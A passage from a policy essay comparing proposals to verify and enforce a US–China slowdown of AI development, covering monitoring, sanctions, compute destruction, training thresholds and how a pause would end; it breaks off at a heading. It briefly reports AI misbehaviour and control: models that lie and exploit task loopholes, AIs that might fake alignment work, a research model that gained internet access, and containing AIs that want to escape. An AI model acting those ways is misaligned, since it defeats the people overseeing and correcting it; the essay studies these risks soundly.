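Cankaya's target is for a monitoring system to add less than 10% to the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%, because he thinks governments and companies won't accept a more expensive one. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, his fleet of 200,000 chips would cost a little over $6 billion, so 1% would be about $60 million. Much of the cost of monitoring will depend on how many links need taps. Taps on the outside link of an inference pod handle modest amounts of data, while those inside a training cluster would have to handle far faster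 traffic, so inference will probably be the first workload that inspectors can monitor cheaply.

Time is a tighter constraint than money. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of Plan A, expects superintelligence that year. *Beyond Training* estimates that secure inference would take two to three years to become widespread after a regulator acts, so even that would not happen until late 2028 or 2029 if a regulator acted now. The Oxford report similarly estimates a few years for known data centres.

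If Kokotajlo is right, the full toolkit will arrive too late to prevent what it was meant to prevent. Ege Erdil, who debated him, gives only about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation is 2040. That would leave time to build and test everything. AI may also speed up verification work, but engineers would still have to manufacture the devices, install them and let hostile experts attack them.

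A deal signed before then would have to use cruder methods. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. An idle data centre is much easier to check than a busy one, because inspectors can disconnect the power and seal the racks, and a site that once drew hundreds of megawatts cannot restart without drawing them again.

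Governments would find a shutdown hard to sustain because it would also stop permitted work, including services that people and businesses use every day. They could soften it by switching some sites back on under simple restrictions. Lucid presents its traffic cap as a first phase for this purpose, because the cap uses standard networking equipment and could later be replaced by taps and reruns. Inspectors could start with an even simpler step, unplugging the fast connections between racks. Neither step would stop a determined government from running reinforcement learning, but both would make it much harder to train a larger model from scratch.

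The AI Futures Project's forecast assumes that nobody slows down, so an early shutdown would allow more time to finish the tools. David argues that a treaty would be less burdensome and more likely if the tools were closer to ready. That seems right, because a government deciding whether to switch off its data centres will want to know how soon it can switch them back on.

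## What happens when someone breaks the agreement

After monitors detect a forbidden training run, the other governments still have to confirm the finding, agree on a response and carry it out before the violator finishes the model. If they take too long, the agreement can fail even if the monitors work perfectly.

A response comes in time only if

time to notice + time to confirm + time to decide + time for the penalty to work < breakout time

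Breakout time here means the time from the first forbidden step until the violator has trained a dangerous model and copied it somewhere safe. The figures below are invented, but they show how much the choice of monitoring and penalty matters.

| Step | Monthly inspections and trade sanctions | Continuous monitoring and a remote cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the breach | Up to 30 days | 1 day |
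| Confirming it on site | 14 days | 2 days |
| Deciding on a response | 21 days | 3 days |
| Waiting for the penalty to work | 90 days | 1 day |
| Total | 155 days | 7 days |

Monthly inspections or a system that responds within seven days would stop a project that needed a year. A project that needed two weeks could finish between monthly inspections, but the seven-day system would still stop it. Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that Plan A would create a compute overhang, a stock of compute built up during the restraint that could speed up AI progress if the restraint ended. By his figures, the overhang could shorten a year-long intelligence explosion to about two weeks by 2033 and to about a day by 2040, when even a seven-day response would be too slow.

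### From the first sign to a copied model

In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo argues for continuous monitoring. If auditors come once a month, a company that wants to cheat has a month before they return. A small team of auditors might also mistake dangerous training for harmless alignment research. Plan A would instead publish the logs of research data centres in real time, so that foreign governments, academics and rival companies could read them. The rivals would have a commercial reason to look hard for violations.

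Accusers would have a reason to exaggerate, so governments would need a quick way to test an accusation. One option is a challenge inspection, in which inspectors visit a suspect site at short notice. They could count the chips and demand the original data behind the hashes the owner had already handed over. If the owner also had to pause the suspect cluster during the visit, the suspected training run could not finish while governments argued about it. An honest owner would lose a few days' work on one cluster.

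The other side has to respond before the violator copies its model elsewhere, because destroying the data centre that made the model would not destroy the copies. In Davidson's account, a determined violator might first undermine the monitoring, then secretly start an intelligence explosion and keep copying out the weights and new algorithms as they improved. Once discovered, it would defend its own data centres for as long as possible and attack its rival's. Even if it lost its data centres, it would start the race to rebuild with a large lead.

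A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take a little over two hours to copy over a link of one gigabit per second. *Introducing Plan A* describes links so slow that copying a model out of a data centre would take decades, and guards who would search people for USB drives. These measures are meant to contain the AIs, and a government could override them in its own data centre. But if a rival's inspectors were watching the links and the doors, they would see the government do this, which would give the rival an early warning.

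### Tariffs, trade and chip supplies

Most disputes would start with something less alarming than a secret intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo imagines a Chinese company working on continual learning, which would let AIs learn rapidly on the job but might break the methods that keep them aligned. The work would show up in the logs, and China's regulator might stop it. If the regulator refused, the United States could protest, impose tariffs or tighten export controls. Plan A sets no fixed penalty for such a case and leaves the two governments to bargain. A government considering a breach would therefore not know what penalty to expect, and might hope for a light one.

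Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would use trade more forcefully. They argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it keeps China permanently in second place, so the United States should seek a deal that binds both countries and be prepared to threaten to throttle trade to get it. The same threat could later help enforce the deal, if trade stayed open only while both sides complied.

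Trade restrictions are a practical penalty because governments can impose them without new hardware, adjust them to the size of the breach and lift them if the accusation proves false. Ordinary firms and consumers in both countries bear the cost, but AI services that hospitals or banks rely on would keep running.

It is less clear that China would believe the threat. In 2025, Beijing restricted shipments of rare earths, the metals used in magnets and electronics. The Wire China (2025) reported that this forced Washington to delay a major expansion of its export controls as part of a one-year truce. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* predicted that Chinese officials would conclude that escalation had worked, and would restrict shipments again if they needed to. According to China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds*, China supplies roughly 70% of the world's rare earths,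 and Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell all earned more revenue in China than in the United States, which gives them good reason to lobby against a trade war. Earlier tariffs also became somewhat less effective as companies rerouted their supply chains to avoid them.

Trade penalties also work slowly. Suppose a successful breakout is worth 100 to the violator, and throttled trade costs a failed violator 2 a month. Assume a successful violator loses nothing, because a country with superintelligence could probably ignore a trade war. If the attempt has a 10% chance of success, the penalty must last almost six months to outweigh the expected gain. At 50%, it must last more than four years. Throttled trade could plausibly deter a minor breach or an attempt that was unlikely to succeed. It would be much weaker against a government that thought it could win quickly, especially one that expected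 American firms to demand a truce within months.

Cutting off chips targets the violation more directly, but it mainly affects future compute. If a country's stock of chips doubles each year, a month without deliveries leaves it with only about 6% less compute than it would have had. That would hardly affect a project a few weeks from finishing.

A supplier also has to be selling chips before it can threaten to stop. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026) describes American policy as caught between trading away technology controls in deals with China and enforcing them firmly, with a middle path more likely than either. Firm enforcement now would leave Washington with fewer sales to suspend later. A pacing deal might therefore work better if it began by letting China buy more chips, on condition that they went to monitored sites.

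### Mutually assured compute destruction

Plan A's last resort is to disable or destroy the data centres. Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, researchers at the AI Futures Project, said on Reserve's podcast *Buying Into the Singularity* that their first draft of the plan had no such measure. They added it because in war games the deal kept collapsing after a few years, for example when a new president rejected it. By then the world had far more compute, so the renewed race was faster and more dangerous than the original.

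Under a proposal called mutually assured compute destruction, each power could shut down or destroy the other's new data centres if the deal collapsed. This is meant to return the world to roughly the compute it had before the deal, both to limit the damage and to punish a violator.

The first method is cryptographic. Each chip would need a fresh digital key from both the United States and China every few hours, or after a set amount of computation. If either country stopped sending keys, the chips would stop working until the keys resumed. Larsen and Dean do not want to rely on this alone, because the owner might hack the mechanism or physically remove it.

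The second method is for each power to build its new data centres where the other could seize them. The United States would build in a country such as Mongolia, and China in a country such as Canada. Neither power would want its chips captured, so staff on site would destroy them first, perhaps with acid or small explosives. Kokotajlo thinks this would be much less likely to start a world war than Chinese missiles landing on data centres near Washington. Dean adds that American data centres in Canada would not serve the purpose, because the United States could probably defend them.

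Each country would also keep some chips at home, beyond its rival's reach. The ratio between the two reserves would match the ratio of the countries' compute before the deal, so neither side could gain by joining and then immediately leaving.

Kokotajlo describes three situations that might trigger destruction: a country pursues an intelligence explosion despite protests, a country stops letting others see what its data centres are doing, or the two powers come into conflict over something else, such as Taiwan. He wants destruction to be so damaging to the government that uses it that none would do so over a tariff, but not so damaging that a government facing complete loss of power would hesitate.

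The host countries would have their own interests. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations rather than sovereign states. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a critic who cannot imagine Canadian voters accepting Chinese data centres, especially as a soft target for the United States. Zvi does not think this would be especially hard if the economics worked. Kokotajlo would look for other hosts if these countries refused, and suggests that a host could own part of the data centres or inspect them. A host could also destroy the data centres, so each power would have to worry about the host government as well as its rival.

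A third AI power would further complicate the choice of where to put data centres. Davidson notes that if Europe caught up, some of its data centres would presumably be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States would then need China's help to stop a European breakout.

### Whether a government would go through with it

Davidson points out that the fear of retaliation, which keeps nuclear powers from attacking, would protect a violator. If the United States broke the deal, China would know that destroying American data centres would lead the United States to destroy China's, so China might decide to race instead.

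The earlier sabotage inequality, q × s × L > C, makes the problem clearer. Plan A's design pushes s, the chance that an attack works, close to 1, but it adds the loss of the government's own data centres to C, the cost of attacking. With L at 100 and invented values for the rest, the last column shows how sure a government must be that its rival is near a decisive lead before it acts:

| Situation | s | C | The government acts once q passes |
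|---|---|---|---|
| AI is a small part of the economy | 0.95 | 20 | 0.21 |
| AI is a large part of the economy | 0.95 | 60 | 0.63 |
| AI is most of the economy | 0.95 | 90 | 0.95 |
| AI is a large part, but the violator may already have copied its model | 0.5 | 60 | 1.2, so it never acts |

The threat to shut down the data centres becomes less believable as the deal succeeds, because economies come to depend on them. In Plan A's story, only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, so a shutdown would stop most of the work that keeps a country running. The reserve chips could support some essential services, but only on the scale of the years before the deal. Davidson thinks the powers would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, since a violator could otherwise rebuild quickly. That would mean losing most of the physical economy.

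Kokotajlo accepts that if American companies produced a persuasive but imperfect safety case and went ahead, other governments might not act and might just hope for the best. He still considers this better than today's race, because the world would have had several years to prepare and the danger would evidently not be great enough to justify destroying the chips. But inaction would not prove that the danger was small. In the third row of the table, a government does nothing even when it sees a 90% chance of a decisive loss, because the consequences of acting would be so bad.

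As a possible fix, Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a violation. This would remove human hesitation, along with the chance for people to catch a mistake. Even a good monitor sometimes raises false alarms, and few governments would risk losing most of their economy to one.

Mistakes could happen even with people in charge. Staff ordered to destroy their chips before capture might mistake a military exercise across the border for an attack. A software fault could interrupt the delivery of keys. Keys that lasted a week rather than six hours would make such faults less disruptive, but they would also let a violator keep computing for up to a week after its rival cut it off.

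Mutual destruction of unprotected compute would also hurt China more than the United States. Davidson reports that in 2040 Plan A gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but splits the protected reserves 80% to 8%. China would fall from more than half of America's compute to a tenth, so it would have little reason to carry out the threat, even against an American breach. An American government that regretted the deal might welcome the result.

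Withholding the keys that a site needs to keep computing is a more promising response than destruction. A government could withhold them from one suspect site for a day while inspectors investigated, then restore them if the alarm was false. Its rival could retaliate in the same way, but both sides would lose only a day's computing at a few sites, which a government could credibly accept.

### How the MIRI draft would be enforced

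The MIRI draft agreement, which does not include deliberately vulnerable data centres, would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, then allow members to use other means to disrupt or slow a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues compare this to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements.

These terms look strongest against a smaller country outside the deal. If the United States and China both cut off its trade and chips, it could not rely on one to make up for losing the other. But if one of the two powers broke the agreement, it would have a seat on the Executive Council that governs it, because the two would be the council's founding members. The other power might then have to choose between a trade war and the kind of sabotage envisaged under MAIM, with the same risk of escalation.

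The draft would leave little time for that choice, because it lets countries keep their chips. A million H100-equivalents, about half of what China had at the end of 2025, could complete a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times the draft's ceiling, in about a month at 40% of their rated speed. Such a run would not necessarily produce superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that scrapping the chips and their supply chain might make a breakout take a decade or more, but they prefer to keep existing AI services available. They are optimistic that strong verification and political will would stop a rogue state.

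The draft's strictness makes enforcement more believable in one way, because AI would stay near its present abilities and economies would depend on it less than under Plan A. A government could therefore shut down data centres with less harm to its own citizens. The draft could also include Plan A's expiring keys without moving any data centres abroad, and Scher and colleagues already want tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips for monitoring. But the keys would need hardware that both powers trust, which Cankaya doubts anyone can build. Chips without the keys would still need inspectors on site who could cut the power.

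## What could still be built and used

Rules against dangerous AI will be hard to sustain if they also stop AI that people badly want. A hypothetical drug company shows how much each proposal would still allow. It rents 1,000 H100s and has three projects in mind:

- a specialist model, trained from scratch to predict how molecules behave in the body, which would use 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about nine days' work with the chips at 40% of their rated speed
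- a larger version that would use ten times as much computation and take about three months
- a research assistant, which the company would make by training an existing general-purpose model further on chemistry, using 2 × 10²³ FLOP

### Under a warning pact or a standoff

Daley's warning pact would hardly affect this company. It forbids only undeclared training runs above an agreed size. Governments worried about surprises would probably set that size near the frontier, far above what 1,000 chips could do in three months. If they set it lower, the company might have to declare the larger model in advance and let monitors confirm its size, but could then train and sell the model.

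Scher and colleagues include a similar measure as an early step toward the agreement they propose. The United States and China would notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on the purpose, abilities and hardware of their most consequential systems. The reports would leave out weights and algorithms, so developers would keep their main secrets.

Under MAIM, rival governments would also leave all three projects alone, since none is a bid for dominance. The company could hide its methods and compete as hard as it liked. But those governments decide for themselves which projects are destabilising, and if the company rented space in the same data centre as one of those projects, it could lose its work in an attack aimed at the other tenant.

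### Under Plan A's rising ceiling

Plan A would let existing companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, keep training models and selling them to businesses, provided they used monitored data centres and stayed below the capability ceiling. In *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments raise the ceiling at the same time and rate in the early 2030s, and people everywhere can use the resulting models. The governments pause the increases in the mid-2030s, when the ceiling is near the level of the best human experts.

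They stop there because of how they plan to control the AIs, which would work inside secured data centres while AIs from other companies and countries watched them and reported anything suspicious to people. Alexander expects this to contain an AI as capable as a brilliant human, even one that wanted to escape, but not a superintelligence. During the pause, vast numbers of these AIs would work on alignment, disease and much else.

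A limit on ability could suit the drug company better than a limit on computation, because it is mainly meant to hold back AIs with broad abilities. The company's specialist model might beat every chemist at one task and be useless at everything else. If regulators in the two countries agreed that the limit didn't cover such a model, the company could probably train both versions. It could also build its assistant, and by the mid-2030s it could use AI researchers as good as the best people in the field.

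Ability is much harder to measure than computation, though. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose compute thresholds because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Under Plan A, a developer might not discover that a model had exceeded the ceiling until the finished model was tested. Raising the ceiling in small steps would make a large overshoot less likely, and a model that did exceed it would at least be inside a guarded data centre.

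The two governments would let each other see all AI research, discuss anything that either disliked, and decide together, case by case, whether to ban it. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, almost anything that an AI researcher could see, including training code and designs for new models, would be visible to everyone.

The drug company might therefore have to give up some secrets. If the rule covered its data centre, competitors could read its training code, but its data would be safer. In the discussion beneath *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, an author of the plan explains that most training data would be kept in a closed database that outsiders could examine only through AIs.

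The company's laboratory might face tighter rules than its models. Plan A would confine AI-driven industry to special economic zones that all parties monitor, partly because technology that cures cancer could also help someone make a biological weapon. A robotic laboratory that made and tested new molecules would probably have to move into one of these zones.

### Under the MIRI draft's thresholds

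The MIRI draft limits computation, and it treats new models differently from finished ones.

| Computation used | Training a new model | Further training of a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | No report or approval |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | Banned |
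| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Anyone could keep up to sixteen H100s together outside a monitored site, enough to perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. Students and small laboratories could therefore still train small models without asking anyone. For a larger run, the developer would have to use only approved techniques, submit its training code, and give inspectors supervised access to all its data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The agreement's technical body could later ask for copies of the partly trained model and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities.

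The drug company could apply to train its specialist model, but foreign inspectors would see its patient records and its library of molecules. They could not take the data away, but they might remember some of it. The draft would ban the other two projects by default, because training the larger model would take more than 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of the assistant would exceed the 10²³ FLOP limit.

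The company might still get an exemption. The draft describes drug discovery research as "permitted and encouraged", and it lists medical technology among the activities that the technical body could exempt. The company could then train the larger model above 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision, unless the United States or China vetoed the exemption. The case for exempting the assistant would be weaker, because the exemption clause mentions the 10²⁴ limit but not the 10²³ one, and extra training might also make a general-purpose model more capable in other ways. The company could cut the extra training by a little more than half, or write better prompts for the existing model, since the draft does not count prompting as training.

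The company's main loss would be access to much better general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. People could still use existing models, including the 50 to 100 that developers had trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Kokotajlo thinks even AI frozen at its present abilities would transform the world over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

It is less certain that governments could keep allowing all existing models. Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. AI engineers now depend heavily on coding agents, so a halt that began today would leave far more capable models in use. Inspectors would have to check that nobody was using those models to invent better training methods. Scher and colleagues consider this much harder than checking that nobody is training a new model. The draft requires owners to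 switch off any chips whose use inspectors cannot verify, so some services people already rely on might have to stop.

### How fast the economy might grow

Plan A's authors do not regard their slowdown as a sacrifice. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. In their story, American output grows by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039, so it nearly doubles each year, even though governments restrict the production of chips and robots. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, guesses 30–60% instead. Over seven years, the difference becomes enormous:

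| Yearly growth | Size of the economy after seven years |
|---|---|
| 7% | 1.6 times as large |
| 30% | 6 times |
| 60% | 27 times |
| 80% | 61 times |

The 7% in the first row is the long-run growth that Wachter and Wachter expect, with substantial risk, drawing on industry forecasts and stock-market valuations. In the "extreme change" scenario of Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and even that is well above mainstream estimates.

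Plan A's forecast assumes that AIs match the best human experts at nearly everything, that robots take over physical work, and that automated factories then build more robots and chips with little human help. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI automation could speed up growth about tenfold. This would raise world economic growth from roughly 3% a year to about 30%, well short of Plan A's figure. The case for such an acceleration is that an AI workforce could expand much faster than a human one, and that increasing labor and capital together might raise output more than proportionally. They also consider nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and Plan A would deliberately create some of those obstacles.

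The plan's main restriction is tradable permits, which governments would use to keep the production of robots and compute from growing more than fourfold a year. In 2032 the American cap would be 80 million robots and five billion H100-equivalents, and a permit for one robot would cost roughly $200,000. Selling every robot permit at that price would raise $16 trillion for the government, or about $47,000 for each American.

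Plan A would pay each citizen a dividend. The review puts it at $45,000 in 2032, but *Introducing Plan A* has it starting at $25,000 in 2033 and reaching $1.6 million in 2035. That is a 64-fold rise in two years, while an economy growing at 80% a year would little more than triple. The dividend is tied to compute, but fourfold yearly growth in compute would account for only a 16-fold rise. The rest would have to come from something else, such as the plan's adjustments for falling prices.

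People would need a payment like this if the forecast came true. In a theoretical model by the economist Restrepo, growth eventually comes from expanding compute, and workers' share of national income falls towards zero.

Séb Krier, who works at an AI laboratory and was previously in the British government, thinks the forecast moves too quickly from AIs that can perform tasks to robots that companies can legally and reliably use in place of nearly all workers. The AI Futures Project replies that he does not engage with the reasoning it has explained at length. If AI cannot soon run the whole supply chain for robots and chips, because some steps still need people or slow construction, growth will be much lower, and so will the payments meant to make the plan popular.

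### What a delay would cost

Growth under Plan A, even if rapid, might come later than in a race that happened to go well, and some patients would die waiting for treatments. Alexander accepts that stopping technological progress has historically been one of the worst bets a society can make, and that waiting is also dangerous because AI might help prevent pandemics and nuclear war. But he thinks a race would probably end in human extinction or rule by a small elite, and that Plan A could still bring cures for cancer by 2035.

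A rough calculation shows how much the acceptable length of a delay depends on the size of the risk. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. Suppose, very pessimistically, that each year of delay causes all of those deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would still be worthwhile if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Removing a 10% risk completely would justify about 13 years of delay. For someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, removing it would justify less than two months.

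The actual loss from delay would be smaller, because AI could not prevent every death and medical research would continue. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much longer wait. Still, the MIRI draft might last for decades, so supporting it requires a higher estimate of the risk, or a lower estimate of the loss from delay, than supporting Plan A does.

### Learning by building

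Krier complains more broadly that Plan A "bakes in too much". He argues that governments usually draft strategies that keep their options open, whereas this plan sets out steps for the whole economy and lets a small elite choose which research to permit. He thinks people come to understand a technology by developing it, and he believes the world would be in a far worse position today if developers had paused at GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019.

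The AI Futures Project replies that Plan A leaves more room for experiment. Companies and governments would have about ten extra years to test AIs and try out regulations before superintelligence arrived, and everyone could see the results. Companies would work out how to align their own models, while regulators would ban only the most dangerous practices. The group agrees that pausing at a low level of AI capability would slow safety research, so its plan continues development until AIs are about as capable as people can control.

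The reply is convincing about time, because a government can correct a bad rule in ten years but probably not in ten months. It is less convincing about the rules. One reader pointed out that compulsory transparency is a very large change to make at the start, so a critic could fairly say that it locks in too much. In the same discussion, the team behind the plan conceded that more government involvement would be a drawback if it predictably went badly, and said that the plan could work with less transparency.

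Krier's point about learning applies more strongly to the MIRI draft, which would stop larger training runs at once. Scher and colleagues accept the loss of learning because nobody can tell in advance which run will produce a dangerous model.

### When the limits reach harmless work

The MIRI draft would restrict research as well as training, because better algorithms would otherwise make its thresholds less effective. The restrictions would cover research on better methods for training general-purpose models, on training spread across unmonitored sites, and on more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications would stay legal.

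That line would be hard to draw. Suppose the drug company's scientists find a way to train their model with a tenth of the data. If the method worked only on molecules, they could publish it. If it also worked on general-purpose models, they might have to report it through a secure government channel, and the technical body could forbid them to publish or teach it. Scher and colleagues cite as one precedent American arms-export rules, which held back private work on cryptography until 1996. Ordinary online banking now depends on cryptography, so such rules can reach well into everyday technology.

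Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude harmless software such as spellcheckers. They hope to keep the research restrictions narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI. *Plan A by AI 2040* expresses more doubt about Plan S, the AI Futures Project's own version of a near-total halt. According to the review, slowing AI progress tenfold would probably require intrusive surveillance and cause frequent conflict over which research was legitimate. Plan A would affect ordinary consumers much less, since its chip census excludes phones and personal computers.

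Limits can also protect companies that are already ahead. Under the MIRI draft, newcomers could not legally use as much computation as the leading companies had used for their existing models. Models that anyone can download would reduce this advantage, but the owners of the strongest private models could keep it for as long as the halt lasted. The ban on better chips would shield today's chip designers from new competitors.

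Plan A would publish algorithms so that other companies could catch up. It still predicts that AI companies will gain more than anyone else from the new economy, though their short-run profits would be much lower than in a race. Krier objects that companies will not invent what they have to give away. He compares using a ceiling to spread AI with calling rent control a housing-supply policy. Plan A counts the weaker incentive to invent as a benefit, because it aims to slow the improvement of algorithms. But publishing algorithms would not make permits cheaper, and a company that must pay $200,000 for each robot needs a lot of money before it can compete.

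### Who would share the benefits

Most countries have neither frontier AI companies nor advanced chip factories, so their share of the benefits would depend largely on what the two powers offered. Daley's pact is an exchange of warnings and includes no commitments to those countries. MAIM leaves the sharing of benefits to a later stage.

Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. Alexander describes these countries as observers without a real vote, and calls the offer "a nice gesture" that the plan does not strictly need. That makes the promise easy to break, because the two powers would lose little by withdrawing it.

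The MIRI draft ties access more firmly to membership. Members could normally buy AI chips, while the technical body would normally refuse sales to anyone else. A drug company in a country outside the agreement could still rent monitored chips in a member country, unless the members decided to ban that too. Members other than the United States and China would have limited influence, because those two would at first be the only countries on the Executive Council.

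Many countries have already joined American initiatives or ones hosted by China. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that 35 countries signed a declaration on AI opportunity under Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the technology supplies AI needs. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil and ten African states, agreed to set up the organization ahead of a conference in Shanghai. Some of these countries would have a reason to stay outside an agreement between the United States and China, and to host the chips and researchers it was meant to control, if it offered them less than they expected from their present partners.

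## How the arrangement would end

Countries considering these limits would want to know how long the limits would last. A deal can expire on a fixed date or end once the parties agree that they have met some condition.

A fixed end date prevents disputes about when the arrangement ends, but it also lets each side wait for the limits to expire. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran restricted the country's centrifuges for about ten years and its uranium enrichment for fifteen. American critics complained that Iran could keep every promise and then lawfully expand its program once the limits lapsed. A government in an AI deal could likewise spend the final years building power stations, hiring researchers and designing the model it would train as soon as the limits expired.

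Cheating also becomes more tempting as the end date approaches. Suppose each remaining year of the deal is worth 4 to a government, and cheating has an expected gain of 12 but ends the deal. With ten years left, the government would lose 40 by cheating, so it complies. With less than three years left, it would lose less than 12, so it does better by cheating. Its rival can make the same calculation and may decide to leave even earlier.

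Ending the arrangement when a condition is met avoids this countdown, but the parties can disagree about whether they have met it. In 1991 the UN Security Council promised to lift its embargo on Iraqi oil once the Council agreed that Iraq had given up its weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the Council never agreed that Iraq had complied, and the embargo lasted until 2003. In an AI deal, a country that expected to win a renewed race would have a reason to declare the technology safe early, while one that expected to lose would have a reason to keep asking for more evidence.

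### A timetable to 2040 and a halt without a date

Plan A has a timetable, but its last steps depend on conditions. Alexander sets out the sequence in *Introducing Plan A*:

| Period | What happens |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | The United States and China agree to locate their chips and open their data centres to each other |
| Early 2030s | They raise the capability ceiling together |
| Mid-2030s | They pause near the level of the best human experts and put the AIs to work on alignment |
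| Around 2040 | If they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, they give them final control over matters such as nuclear weapons |
| 2040 or later | The AIs begin an intelligence explosion once they have a method that will keep a superintelligence aligned |

The handover to aligned AIs around 2040 would remove much of the time pressure. Alexander reasons that only people would break the deal, run a secret project or start a nuclear war, so aligned AIs with the final say could prevent all three. Elected and party leaders would still set policy, but an AI would refuse a groundless order to launch the missiles. In the story, the intelligence explosion follows soon afterwards, but Alexander says this is "just for narrative flow" and that he would let the AIs take until 2100 if they needed that long to be sure of their methods.

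Plan A's slowdown is temporary, but the controls that replace it might be permanent. Governments would move from a treaty, which either could leave, to relying on AIs that neither could overrule on the most important questions. A mistake about alignment could then be impossible to undo, so the handover is a more serious decision than raising the ceiling.

The MIRI draft has no timetable. Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until the critical problems of alignment are solved, which could take decades. They see little point in setting an end date when nobody knows how hard those problems are, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. The parties could change the compute thresholds during the halt.

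### Who would decide that AI is safe

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council would presumably decide when to lift the halt. If the United States and China both had to agree, either could prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety. The council would also need a science of alignment that does not exist yet. Scher and colleagues write that nobody, including regulators and any international standards body, knows how to align advanced AI with human values.

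Evidence of failure is easier to collect than evidence of success. Scher and colleagues cite current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. But they expect much harder problems to appear only in AIs so capable that people could not recover from a mistake. If so, a good record with weaker AIs would be little evidence of how stronger ones will behave.

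Large-scale testing would help only up to a point. If an AI passed three million independent tests without a failure, its testers could be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a million tries. But a million copies each making one important decision a day might still produce a failure every day. The result would also apply only to situations like those in the tests, and nobody can safely test what an AI would do if it really could seize power.

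Plan A would gather several kinds of evidence during its long pause. People would read the AIs' written reasoning, and researchers would create misaligned AIs under tight control to see how they behaved. At best, the research would produce a new kind of AI, more mathematical than today's, whose alignment people could prove. Because AIs would do most of this work, researchers would first have to make sure that the AIs were not faking it. Rival governments might accept a proof that each could check for itself, but they would find it much harder to agree on a judgement that relied on the other side's AIs.

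#### The companies' stopping points

AI companies are already debating a smaller version of this question. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies adopt common limits and not cross each one until they had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His main measure is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training.

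GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. The number of options therefore fell from about 2.7 to 2.1.

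A limit on loss would be easy to state, but loss is hard to compare between companies because OpenAI and Anthropic each measure it on their own private code. Loss also leaves out the effect of reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability.

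Companies that reached the limit could therefore keep improving their models by other means. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea of shared measures but says a complete system would have to make up for these gaps. The Rupture Brief reports that he also raised the possibility of outside evaluators working inside the companies.

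For now the companies largely judge themselves. In September 2026 six of them signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Such an accord could somewhat reassure American officials, but it gives China no right to check anything.

OpenAI decided when to begin its recent pause and when it was safe to resume, and no rival state verified the halt. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, as it explained that November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Its leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote that the pause came "at a real competitive cost", but The Rupture Brief notes that their essay names no outside verifier or government overseer. Eleven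 days may have been enough to fix a containment problem, but the pause gave foreign governments no evidence that would justify slowing their own work.

### What limits a deal's life

The deal may not last long enough for the parties to make AI safe. *Introducing Plan A* describes three main pressures on it: political decay, a covert project catching up, and technology that lets developers do more with less compute.

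#### Political decay

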